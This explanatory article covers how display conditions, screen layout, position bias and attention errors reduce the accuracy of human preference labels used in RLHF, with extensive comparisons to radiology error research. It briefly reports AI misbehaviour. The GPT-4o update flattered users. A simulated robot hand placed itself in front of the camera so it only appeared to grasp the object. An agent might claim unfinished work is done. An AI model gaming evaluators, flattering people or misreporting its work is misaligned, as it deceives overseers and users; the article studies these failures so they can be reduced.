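# How Perception, Attention and Viewing Conditions Limit the Quality of Human Feedback

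## Preference labels, reward models and how judgement errors are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. People compare samples of the system's output and record which they think is better, and training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply tactful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard version in 2017. The method became famous through ChatGPT in 2022.

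The method learns its goal from human judgements, so it also learns from the mistakes in them. Evaluators, the people who compare answers (companies also call them raters, annotators or labelers), may skim a long answer, rush, or lack the knowledge to notice that a confident paragraph is wrong. Casper and colleagues list fading attention, time limits and lack of interest among the causes of simple errors, and they point out that evaluators paid per example have a reason to cut corners. It is harder to say how much each of these matters. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that even the effect of small changes in the labeling screen has had little study. Researchers have been counting the errors of radiologists, who face similar limits, since at least the 1940s.

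### From a choice to a reward

RLHF normally starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The interface for collecting these labels varies by company. In an early version at Anthropic, the evaluator held a conversation with the model and marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so the evaluator could not declare a tie. Training then used only which reply the evaluator preferred, so weak and strong preferences counted the same.

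A preference label is also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative and need not be correct. For example, both answers may contain the same false date.

The next step turns a pile of such labels into a number that a computer can optimise. Developers train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score r. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every item as having a hidden strength and every choice as a noisy reflection of two strengths:

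P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance. If A leads by 1 point, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it leads by 3 points, to about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change the chances.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the evaluator chose. If answer A currently scores 1 point higher than answer B, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. When the evaluator chose B, the adjustment raises B's score relative to A's by the same amount whether B was better or the evaluator overlooked a mistake in it.

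In the last step, the language model writes new answers to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them, so no evaluator has to read them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score at best approximates what people want. Teams often repeat the whole cycle several times, collecting new labels on the latest model's outputs.

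Human labels are no longer the only source of reward. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that comes with tests, developers reward the model for passing the check. Elsewhere, a second AI model often judges the response, sometimes against criteria written for that prompt. Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026, and an AI judgement at under a cent. Even so, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, describes human feedback as still central to the later stages of training. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, reports using workers from data platforms for preference selection and safety testing. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on two sets of human preferences plus some synthetic safety data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*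 (2026), it collected new preference data and used RLHF to train the "teacher" model responsible for chat. Lambert says leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The proportions of human and AI labels in their newest models are not public.

### What a screening reader does

Radiology is a useful comparison for human feedback because radiologists also check many cases, most of them normal, for faults that seldom appear. The images stay on file, so others can review them years later, and in many cases the correct diagnosis becomes known. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) collects error studies going back to 1949 and cites an estimate that radiologists err in 3–5% of their everyday reports.

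Breast screening in England is the most regular example of this routine. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms (breast X-rays) of just over a million women, read by 360 specialists. The software lists the women screened at one place on one day, with a median of 35 women per list. The reader takes each woman in turn, searching her images for signs of cancer and deciding whether to call her back for further tests. The median decision takes 36 seconds, but a minority of slow cases raises the mean to 69. Readers set their own pace, choose their own breaks and often work through several lists in a row. They must read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year to stay qualified.

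A second reader then judges the same women, which is called double reading, and arbitration settles any disagreements. Most of the centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, so the second opinion was not fully independent. The researchers therefore analysed only the first readers' decisions.

Screening found biopsy-proven cancer in 8,761 women, or 0.82% of the total. Another 2,046 women developed symptoms and received a diagnosis within three years, so screening caught about 81% of the cancers diagnosed in that time. This standard of truth is strong compared with those in most research on human judgement, but the registry has no record of women who moved abroad, and some of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening.

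Each decision has one of four outcomes. Recalling a woman who has cancer is a hit, and sending her home is a miss. Recalling a woman without cancer is a false alarm, and sending her home is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of women without cancer whom the reader recalls. Doctors call H sensitivity and 1 − F specificity. The recall rate is the share of all women whom the reader recalls, whether or not they have cancer. A clinic can compute the recall rate the same day, but it won't know the hit rate for years.

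Round numbers close to those in the English data show why all these terms are necessary. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and a reader recalls 40 women, including 8 of the 10, the hit rate is 80%, the recall rate is 4% and the false-alarm rate is about 3%. The reader has made the right decision for 966 women, but a reader who recalled nobody would have been right for 990. When the prevalence of a fault (the share of items that contain it) is this low, people can get a higher percentage of decisions right by never reporting the fault than by looking for it.

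### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard framework for errors in medical imaging, avoids this problem by splitting performance into two quantities. It assumes that every case gives the reader some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty cases give more on average, but the amount varies among both faulty and sound cases, forming two overlapping bell curves. The reader reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a cut-off.

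Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If the curves are normal and equally wide, both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

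A reader with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a z(H) of about 1 and a z(F) of about −1, so d′ is about 2 and c = 0. This reader misses 16% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 16% of the sound cases, with no bias towards either answer. Suppose the same reader becomes stricter about what counts as a fault, with no change in eyesight or knowledge. At c = 1, the false-alarm rate drops to about 2% and the hit rate to 50%. The share of faults missed roughly triples, while d′ is still 2.

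The reader of 1,000 mammograms above has a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about 0.5, which means the reader discriminates fairly well but is somewhat reluctant to recall. Low d′ and a misplaced criterion have different remedies. Training or a better display might raise d′, while correcting the criterion may take only a different instruction or a different mix of cases, since the criterion tends to rise when targets are rare.

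These measures apply only partly to preference labeling. They apply almost unchanged when an evaluator inspects outputs one at a time and flags the unsafe or incorrect ones. In a comparison, the evaluator has to choose one answer, so there is no cut-off for reporting a fault, but the evaluator may habitually favour one position, such as the left. Discriminability still applies if exactly one of the two answers contains the fault and the fault should decide the choice. On the same assumptions as before, an evaluator with a d′ of 2 would then pick the sound answer about 92% of the time. If both answers are sound, or both are faulty in the same way, the choice depends on something else, often taste, and there may be no hit or miss to count.

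### Random and systematic error, accuracy and agreement

The damage that mistakes do to a dataset depends on their kind as well as their number. Random errors vary unpredictably from one judgement to the next. For example, an evaluator might mix up two answers and click on the wrong one, but the next slip may favour the other side. Averaging greatly reduces this kind of error. If five evaluators are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 94% of the time.

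Systematic error shifts judgements in the same direction each time, so averaging more of them measures the shift more precisely but doesn't remove it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that several changes contributed together, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, probably made the problem worse.

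The usual mathematical description of RLHF has an obvious place for random error but not for systematic error. Casper and colleagues write an evaluator's feedback as a function of the person, the output and a random noise term. They warn that this description departs from reality in several ways, including that mistakes can be correlated across evaluators. For instance, when evaluators are asked to pick text that satisfies a set of constraints, many may come to favour evasive answers that contain little information. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. This comparison is plausible, but it doesn't justify treating human bias as zero.

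People can agree and still be wrong, because accuracy compares a judgement with the truth, while agreement compares it with another judgement. If two readers both pass a mammogram as clear and a biopsy later finds the cancer that was visible on it, they agreed perfectly but were both wrong. Brady uses "error" where a correct answer exists that the radiologist should have reached, and "discrepancy" for many of the cases where competent people differ. He also concedes that radiology often has to rely on agreement, the weaker standard. Tissue samples provide proof for some patients, but the commonly accepted definition of an interpretive error is a substantial departure from what one's peers would have said.

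Preference data relies far more heavily on that weaker standard, and the terminology can hide this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses "ground-truth" for the preference rankings that the reward model has to reproduce, whereas in radiology the phrase would mean the biopsy result. A reward model that matched every ranking would still be wrong wherever the rankings were wrong.

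## Displays, lighting and page layout

Some labels are wrong because the display didn't show the evaluator the fault. A faint shadow on an X-ray can be invisible on a dim monitor, and a false sentence can be hidden below the visible part of a scrolling box. Faulty and sound cases then look almost the same to the evaluator, so d′, the signal detection measure of how well someone can tell them apart, is close to zero regardless of skill or effort.

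### How stray light hides detail

Luminance is the amount of light that a surface sends towards the viewer, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, in lux. A screen emits its own light but also reflects some of the ambient light, meaning the light already in the room. Sund (2022), in *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges*, defines the black and white levels that the viewer actually sees by adding this reflection to both:

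black level = minimum luminance + (room illuminance × reflection coefficient)

white level = maximum luminance + (room illuminance × reflection coefficient)

luminance ratio = white level / black level

The reflection adds the same luminance everywhere, but the eye responds more to proportions than to absolute amounts, so dark areas lose the most visible contrast. Suppose a screen has a minimum luminance of 0.5 cd/m², a maximum of 250 and a reflection coefficient of 0.005, the value that Sund assumes for a medical display. In a 10-lux room the reflection adds only 0.05 cd/m², and the luminance ratio is about 455. In a 500-lux office it adds 2.5 cd/m², and the ratio drops to 84. If a faint spot emits 0.6 cd/m² against a background of 0.5, it is about 18% brighter than the background in the dim room but only about 3% brighter in the office.

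Even that is only approximately true, so medical imaging uses a unit based on experiments with human viewers, the just-noticeable difference (JND). A JND is the smallest change in luminance that a typical viewer can detect under standard conditions. The number of JNDs between a screen's black and its white is roughly the number of greys a person could tell apart on it. A screen that runs from 1 to 350 cd/m², the range the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends for diagnosis, covers 582 JNDs.

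*Development of a randomised contrast detail digital phantom for observer detectability study* (Nizam, Ng and Abdullah, 2006) tested how lighting affects detection, using a phantom, which is an artificial test object or image that stands in for a patient. The phantom was a black image with a grid of 36 squares, 16 of which contained a faint disk. Ten radiographers rated each square from 1 (disk definitely absent) to 5 (definitely present), with the monitor set to 80 or 120 cd/m² and the room lit at 30, 50 or 70 lux.

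The radiographers detected the two larger sizes of disk, 1.4 and 2 mm wide, almost perfectly, but did worse as the disks got smaller. They also did worse in brighter room light, especially on the 80 cd/m² monitor compared with the 120 cd/m² one. Because the test used plain disks on a cathode-ray monitor, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a modern workstation, but the effect was in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

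Nizam and colleagues kept the monitor's brightness fixed while they raised the room light, so the image lost contrast. Sund raised screen brightness and room light together. Ten observers judged whether a barely visible pattern of bars was vertical or horizontal. The screen's luminance ranged from 1 to 250, 6 to 500 or 12 to 750 cd/m², and the room light rose from almost nothing to 110 lux, but every setting covered the same 533 just-noticeable differences (JNDs). For coarse bars, observers needed a contrast of about half a JND to answer correctly 75% of the time, with no systematic difference between settings. Fine bars needed almost ten times as much contrast. Observers did worst on dark areas of the dimmest screen, even though it was in the darkest room and had the highest luminance ratio.

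A bright room is therefore not a problem if the screen is bright enough and calibrated for that room, but someone labeling at home beside a window is unlikely to have calibrated theirs. Ordinary 8-bit screens are also limited to 256 greys. If those greys span 533 just-noticeable differences (JNDs), each step is about 2 JNDs, or four times the contrast that Sund's observers needed for the coarse bars.

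Radiology has recommended levels for both room light and screen brightness. Ruuge, Gao and Erdi (2019), in *Performance of primary diagnostic monitors (PDMs) over time*, cite an American limit of 50 lux for non-mammography reading rooms, and the rooms they measured in New York averaged under 10 lux. Xiong and Sirintrapun (2026), in *Display performance and standards for primary digital pathology sign-out*, give about 25–40 lux as the best room light for radiology and a minimum screen brightness of 350 cd/m², or 420 cd/m² for mammograms. For pathologists, who diagnose disease from images of stained tissue, Xiong and Sirintrapun recommend a screen brightness of at least 300 cd/m² and preferably 400–500 cd/m². They know of no recommendation for room light in pathology.

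Colour matters more in pathology than in radiology. Xiong and Sirintrapun describe a breast cancer test in which a very faint brown stain can decide whether a patient qualifies for a drug. A screen that renders colour poorly could hide or exaggerate the stain. They also cite studies that found little diagnostic difference between expensive medical monitors and good consumer ones, as long as the laboratory keeps checking them. The checks are necessary because screens change. When Ruuge and colleagues measured 66 diagnostic monitors a year apart, 17 had become dimmer and 24 brighter, perhaps because of automatic recalibration. Most of the changes were small, and the researchers could not tell whether they affected any diagnosis.

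### Images, video and sound

This evidence carries over best to preference labels for AI-generated images and video, where the fault may be a slight blur or a band of false colour in a smooth sky. Television engineers have had international rules for judging such faults since 1974. The current version, the International Telecommunication Union's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), usually known as BT.500, specifies a dim room and a screen with a peak luminance of 70–250 cd/m². The inactive screen should have no more than 2% of that peak luminance. For an ordinary high-definition picture, the best viewing distance is 3.2 times the picture's height. Testers check every viewer's eyesight and colour vision, normally use at least 15 viewers, and end each session within half an hour.

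BT.500 also has settings that imitate a living room, with 200 lux falling on the screen and a peak luminance of up to 500 cd/m². In either case, testers should report the screen's make, model and size, because there is some evidence that screen size influences the scores.

Developers of image generators collect too many judgements to control most viewing conditions. *Pick-a-Pic* and *HPD*, two collections of human choices between images, are among the main sources of training data for matching image generators to human preferences, according to *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026). The second version of HPD contains 798,000 choices over 434,000 images, according to *HPSv3* (2025). For *GameLabel-10K* (2024), researchers recruited players of a mobile strategy game, *Armchair Commander*, who presumably labeled the images on their own phones. To catch random clicking, the researchers included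 pairs in which one image belonged to a different prompt. This check would not detect poor viewing conditions, since a careful player with a dim, scratched phone could still pass it.

Researchers can check screens remotely. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, or P.910, is a standard for testing video, audio and the two together. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) adapts it for paid online workers. Each worker enlarges a picture of a credit card until it matches the real size, so the software can calculate the size of a pixel and run an eye test. The worker then counts circles and triangles barely distinguishable from their grey backgrounds, which they can do only if the screen and the room light are suitable. Pairs of slightly blurred images show whether the worker is sitting too close or too far away.

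Naderi and Cutler tested the method on clips that laboratory viewers had already rated. With the complete procedure, the workers' average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the laboratory's. Without the calibration and brightness tasks, the correlation was 0.91, and the share of clips whose ratings differed significantly from the laboratory's rose from 16% to 23%. But five earlier runs of the complete procedure had given correlations between 0.92 and 0.96, so part of that drop may come from using different workers. Viewing distance made a larger difference. Ratings from workers who passed the distance check correlated at 0.93 with the laboratory's, against 0.83 for those who failed it, although people who fail such checks may also be less careful in general.

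These correlations are high even without calibration, but they are for averages of many ratings per clip. A pair in a preference dataset may have only one or a few labels, so one bad screen affects the result more.

Safonov and Vatolin (2026), in *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, come closer to the way preference data is collected. Nearly 10,000 people made 250,000 choices between compressed versions of the same videos on more than 300 Android phone models. An app recorded the type of screen and took readings every second of its brightness and, on phones with a light sensor, the surrounding light. Screen brightness varies widely, since some new flagship phones peak above 2,500 cd/m² while many owners turn the brightness down to save the battery.

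The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores separately for phones with small, medium and large screens and compared them with scores from desktop monitors. Agreement rose steadily with screen size. Phones with LCD screens also agreed with the desktop scores better than phones with LED screens, perhaps because most desktop monitors are LCDs. The desktop scores are only a reference point, not the truth. People chose their own phones, so the owners of small ones may differ from the owners of large ones in other ways.

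The Bradley–Terry model gives each video a single strength, whatever screen people watch it on. Safonov and Vatolin used a different model, in which the probability of choosing one video over another also depends on the screen's size, resolution, brightness and type and on the surrounding light. Screen brightness and size had the most influence. The researchers then used this information to adjust existing programs that predict how good a video will look. For VMAF, a widely used program from Netflix, the rank correlation with individual votes rose from 0.51 to 0.60 on a phone model they had excluded from the training data. A few programs got slightly worse on some phones, and part of the gain may come simply from training on this type of vote.

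Some researchers prefer uncontrolled conditions on principle. *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024) used online workers, even though the display affects how such video looks, because people will watch it at home on all sorts of screens. This is a good argument when the evaluators' screens resemble the users' screens, but it fails if most of the labels come from phones and the pictures end up on televisions or in print. Any evaluator using a phone would then miss faults too small to see on it, so the error would be systematic.

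None of these studies measured how many choices in a dataset such as HPD would change on a calibrated monitor. Unlike two compressions of one video, which differ only in visual quality, two AI-generated images usually differ in content as well, and a hand with six fingers is visible on almost any screen. The display therefore probably matters less for obvious mistakes than for fine texture, dark scenes and slight flicker, but this is an inference.

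Background noise interferes with sound much as stray light interferes with a picture. A low hum that is obvious through headphones may be inaudible from a laptop in a café. Naderi and Cutler mention an ITU standard for online speech tests, P.808, which includes a check of the worker's equipment and surroundings. The ITU also approved general guidance on crowdsourced tests of media quality in 2018. The VQEG eLetter (2014), a newsletter of the Video Quality Experts Group, lists what testers should record, including the noise level, the light in lux, the audio system and the position of the speakers. It notes that a full description may be impossible when people take a phone home. These documents show what engineers consider worth controlling, but not how often a noisy room would change someone's choice between two AI-generated voices.

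### Text and page layout

Radiology's limits on luminance and room light hardly apply to text, because black letters on a white page have far more contrast than a shadow on a mammogram. Even in the 500-lux office described above, the page is about 80 times brighter than the letters. Glare may annoy the evaluator, but a wrong date is as legible on a cheap laptop as on a diagnostic monitor.

For text, the amount shown on screen at once and its arrangement matter more. If each answer sits in a box with its own scroll bar, the evaluator can't see a mistake near the end without scrolling down, and evaluators may skip text even when it is in view. A wide screen can show two answers side by side, so the evaluator can check a claim in one against the other, but a phone usually has to put the second answer below the first, so the evaluator compares them partly from memory. Formatting can also change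 the comparison, because an answer with headings and lists may look well organised in one interface and show up as text cluttered with asterisks and number signs in another. These effects are plausible, but the evidence here includes no direct measurements of how scrolling or formatting affects preference data.

The evidence on position is better, and much of it comes from search engines. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, describe a test at Microsoft's Bing in which 1,000 untrained judges compared two pages of search results. The pages differed only in their background, which was the usual white on one and a neon green that made the text hard to read on the other. Half the judges saw the green page on the left, and 32% of them preferred it, compared with 21% of the half who saw it on the right.

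Position made a surprisingly large difference to the choice, given that nobody could confuse the two pages. The figures would fit a group in which 11% of judges always clicked on the left page and the rest chose on the merits, with about a quarter of the rest preferring green. Other mixtures would fit too, and Thomas and colleagues don't say which is right.

The effect was much smaller among experienced judges, with the page on the left gaining about 2%. These judges gave more than 50,000 labels on about 5,000 pairs of pages, and each pair appeared five times in each arrangement. The tests used different pages as well as different judges, so experience may not explain the whole gap. Thomas and colleagues think a 2% shift matters when two pages differ slightly, but not when they are radically different. Slight differences are common in RLHF, where both answers may come from the same model.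 Showing each system equally often on each side removes the effect from the average, but not from individual labels.

The direction of position bias can vary, so subtracting a fixed bonus for the left side from every dataset would be a mistake. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected choices between two language-model answers from three to five annotators per task. Annotators favoured the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If position alone caused this difference, its effect would be about 0.13 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. The researchers suggest that the answer people read last may leave a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often. The second answer also won by a similar margin when annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer separately, which fits a real difference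 in quality, although position could have influenced those ratings too.

A new interface may also fail to bring the improvement its designers hoped for. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators judge computer-written summaries at Google. In the old interface, the annotators picked the best of five summaries. The new one, designed with their help, was easier to read and could highlight every occurrence of a chosen word in the article and the summaries. Average agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one.

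This doesn't show that highlighting harmed the judgements. The annotators had used the old interface for six months and had never seen the new one. The new interface also gave them a harder task, because they now ranked as many of the best summaries as they wished. Agreement over the last 100 annotations with it rose to 0.52, which suggests that practice helped. Kappa also measures agreement, not whether the choices were right. The pilot's most useful finding may be that all six annotators said highlighting was useful, although one never highlighted a word and another made more than a quarter of all the highlights. Gooding and colleagues point out that employees may feel obliged to praise a tool that their employer has built.

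Extra information on the screen can also change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short stretches of driving by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. People could reasonably judge a stretch by the points it earned or by how far it fell short of the best possible driving. When the researchers displayed the figure for one of these standards, people's choices moved close to that standard, although the scoring rules stayed the same. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was significant only in some settings. The experiment used routes on a map rather than written answers, but a labeling screen that displays a word count or an automatic accuracy score could plausibly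 influence choices in a similar way.

### What the camera leaves out

A bright, well-arranged screen can still show the evaluator too little. In 2017, OpenAI described using human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The evaluators watched through a camera, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

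The evaluators may have been attentive and known exactly what a successful grasp looks like, but from that angle a hand in front of the object looked much like a grasp. Training therefore rewarded the hand for staying where it only appeared to grasp the object. More evaluators watching the same clips would probably have made the same mistake. OpenAI reported this as an example without saying how many evaluators were misled, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. To reduce a similar problem in radiology, breast screening normally includes X-rays of each breast from two angles, because overlapping tissue can hide a tumour in one of them.

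OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Evaluators of written work can also lack information they need. An evaluator who reads only an AI agent's final message may be unable to tell whether the agent finished the task or just described it convincingly as finished. Showing the evaluator the files the agent changed, or the results of a test, would provide the missing information.

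## Where evaluators look and what they miss

An evaluator can miss a fault even when it is sharp, bright and in the middle of the screen. The eye takes in fine detail only around the point where it rests, so anyone inspecting an X-ray or a page of text has to look at one place after another and will skip some of them. People also sometimes look straight at a fault without recognising it, or notice something odd and decide that it doesn't matter. Eye tracking, which records where a person's eyes rest and for how long, helps researchers tell these cases apart.

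### Three ways to miss a nodule

The best-known way of sorting misses comes from the radiologist Harold Kundel and his colleagues, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules (small, round growths that may be cancer). They classified each miss by how long the reader's eyes stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, or about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. If the eyes never came that close, the miss counted as a search error. If they stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds, it counted as a recognition error, meaning the reader had looked at the nodule but not picked it out from its surroundings. If they stayed longer, it counted as a decision error, because the reader had presumably seen something and judged it harmless. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the misses were search errors,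 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

These misses need different remedies. A reader who never looked at the bottom of the left lung needs something that directs them there, such as a fixed order for searching every image. A reader who studied the nodule and dismissed it may need more training, an earlier X-ray for comparison or a lower threshold for reporting, since searching more thoroughly won't help. After a recognition error, a second look at the same place may be enough.

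Researchers have tried to prompt that second look. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, describes work in which readers saw an image again with feedback based on where their eyes had lingered, and their performance improved by 16%. Such feedback can't point to a nodule that the reader never looked at, but the review also reports that readers had looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) tests software that doesn't depend on gaze. It compares a radiologist's finished marks with its own and points out suspicious areas that the radiologist didn't mark. In a test, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, and 44% of its suggestions were right. However, the researchers had created the "misses" by deleting radiologists' marks at random,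 and the abnormalities that people actually overlook are probably harder to spot.

Kundel's percentages apply to nodules on chest X-rays and don't hold for every kind of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reviews work on scans that show the body in three dimensions. In one study of lung CT, decision errors made up a fairly small share of the misses. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and hardly any were search errors. The mix of errors also varies with how radiologists search. Some radiologists reading lung CT search each slice before moving to the next ("scanners"), while others watch one region as they scroll through the slices ("drillers"). Search errors accounted for 60% of the scanners' misses and 30% of the drillers'.

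The time limit is also rough, because some faults take longer to recognise than others. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that a single cut-off therefore misclassifies some misses. When radiologists said aloud what they were attending to, researchers attributed fewer misses to decision errors than when they used gaze times alone. Researchers can tell fairly reliably whether a reader looked at a fault, but classifying a miss as a recognition or decision error is partly a guess about what the reader was thinking.

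### Finding one fault and missing the next

A reader who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the first find satisfied the reader, who then stopped looking. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) cites a study of bone X-rays that each showed several abnormalities. Radiologists detected the first abnormality about 78% of the time, but the second and third only about 40%.

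This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Readers tend to find the easiest abnormality first, so the remaining ones are harder and readers would miss more of them anyway. A better test uses two versions of the same image. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers read 58 chest X-rays, half of which showed a real abnormality. The observers read each X-ray once as it was and once with a simulated nodule added. If they detect the real abnormality less well when the nodule is present, the nodule must be responsible. Psychologists have found the same effect in people searching for letters on a screen. When they corrected for the difficulty of the remaining targets, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

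The original explanation has held up less well. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on X-rays with one. In another, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Finding a fracture may make people look for more fractures and overlook something different, or remembering the first find may use up attention that they need for the next. In support of the second idea, people searching a screen missed fewer second targets if the first one vanished after they found it. Stopping early does seem to explain some misses, because people who searched for less time after their first find missed more. (People also give up sooner when faults are rare, but that doesn't depend on having found one.)

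The effect may also have changed over the years. In Berbaum and Krupinski's *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, an added nodule had no measurable effect on how accurately readers detected other abnormalities or on how long they looked. But it did make them more reluctant to report the others, which in signal detection terms means a higher criterion with about the same discriminability. The researchers could not explain the change, but suggest that training and practice may have changed.

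There is only weak evidence that checklists reduce satisfaction of search, though *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a recent guide to reading mammograms, recommends them against lapses of attention. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, by Laroia, Thompson and colleagues, mentions an earlier test in which readers had to turn away from the image to use a checklist, and the checklist showed no benefit. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell found that even computer prompts that always marked the nodule correctly didn't reduce the effect on detection of other abnormalities. Saying aloud what they were looking at did help readers, perhaps because it made them more deliberate.

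Similarly, an evaluator comparing two answers may spot a wrong date early in one and choose the other without noticing its dangerous advice. Researchers could test this with the radiology design, by adding an obvious small mistake to an answer and measuring whether evaluators then miss a serious one that they otherwise catch.

### Faults that nobody expects

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists would notice something unexpected in a scan. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the 24 (83%) didn't see it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task also missed it.

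Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. Radiologists can miss disease in a similar way. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) failed to report the mass and 15 (30%) the lymph nodes. Years of experience didn't predict who would notice.

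The mass lay outside the chest wall, where someone searching for lung nodules has little reason to look, so some of these failures may have been search errors. Hults and colleagues are generally cautious about the medical evidence. They count a failure as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected, people could do their main task without noticing it, and the researchers measured noticing directly, for instance by asking. Many of the 14 papers they reviewed do not meet these criteria. The difference between search errors and inattentional blindness matters because experience should help people notice faults they know might appear, but may not help with unexpected ones.

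People can also fail to notice that something is missing. Taylor cites an experiment in which radiologists saw chest X-rays with one collarbone removed, and about 60% missed it. When they had a relevant clue, for example that the X-ray was part of a search for spreading cancer, 83% noticed. An evaluator could overlook a missing safety warning in the same way, since there is no wrong sentence to look at.

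Written reports are a closer comparison with AI answers. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one and describe anything abnormal. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence between two sentences about bones in one report. When it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% of the doctors noticed it. Only 22% noticed when it was a normal eye examination result, which has no place in a report on a scan of that part of the body. The two sentences were equally legible, and colleagues who knew to look for the inserted text had found it easily.

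Some of the doctors may have seen the eye result but not mentioned it, because a normal eye is not an abnormality and nobody asked them directly about odd sentences. The true gap could therefore be smaller. Still, the result fits what one would expect of AI answers, where evaluators are probably less likely to notice a false sentence in the right style than an absurd one.

### Interruptions

Phone calls also interrupt radiologists. At some hospitals, a doctor on a 12-hour night shift takes about 72 calls, and one observational study found more disputed diagnoses in periods with more calls. Busy periods may differ in other ways too, so Drew, Williams and colleagues staged interruptions in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (2018).

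Eighteen radiologists in Utah read 11 cases, four of which contained important findings that other doctors had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of those four, the phone rang and a recorded voice asked for an opinion on another patient. The interrupted cases varied between radiologists so that difficult cases would not distort the comparison. The first call slowed the radiologists from 8.8 minutes on a comparable case to 11.1 minutes on the interrupted one, excluding time spent on the other patient. The second call made no difference (7.0 minutes with the call and 7.1 without). In a separate experiment, 16 radiologists stopped to fill in a short form and spent no extra time on the case.

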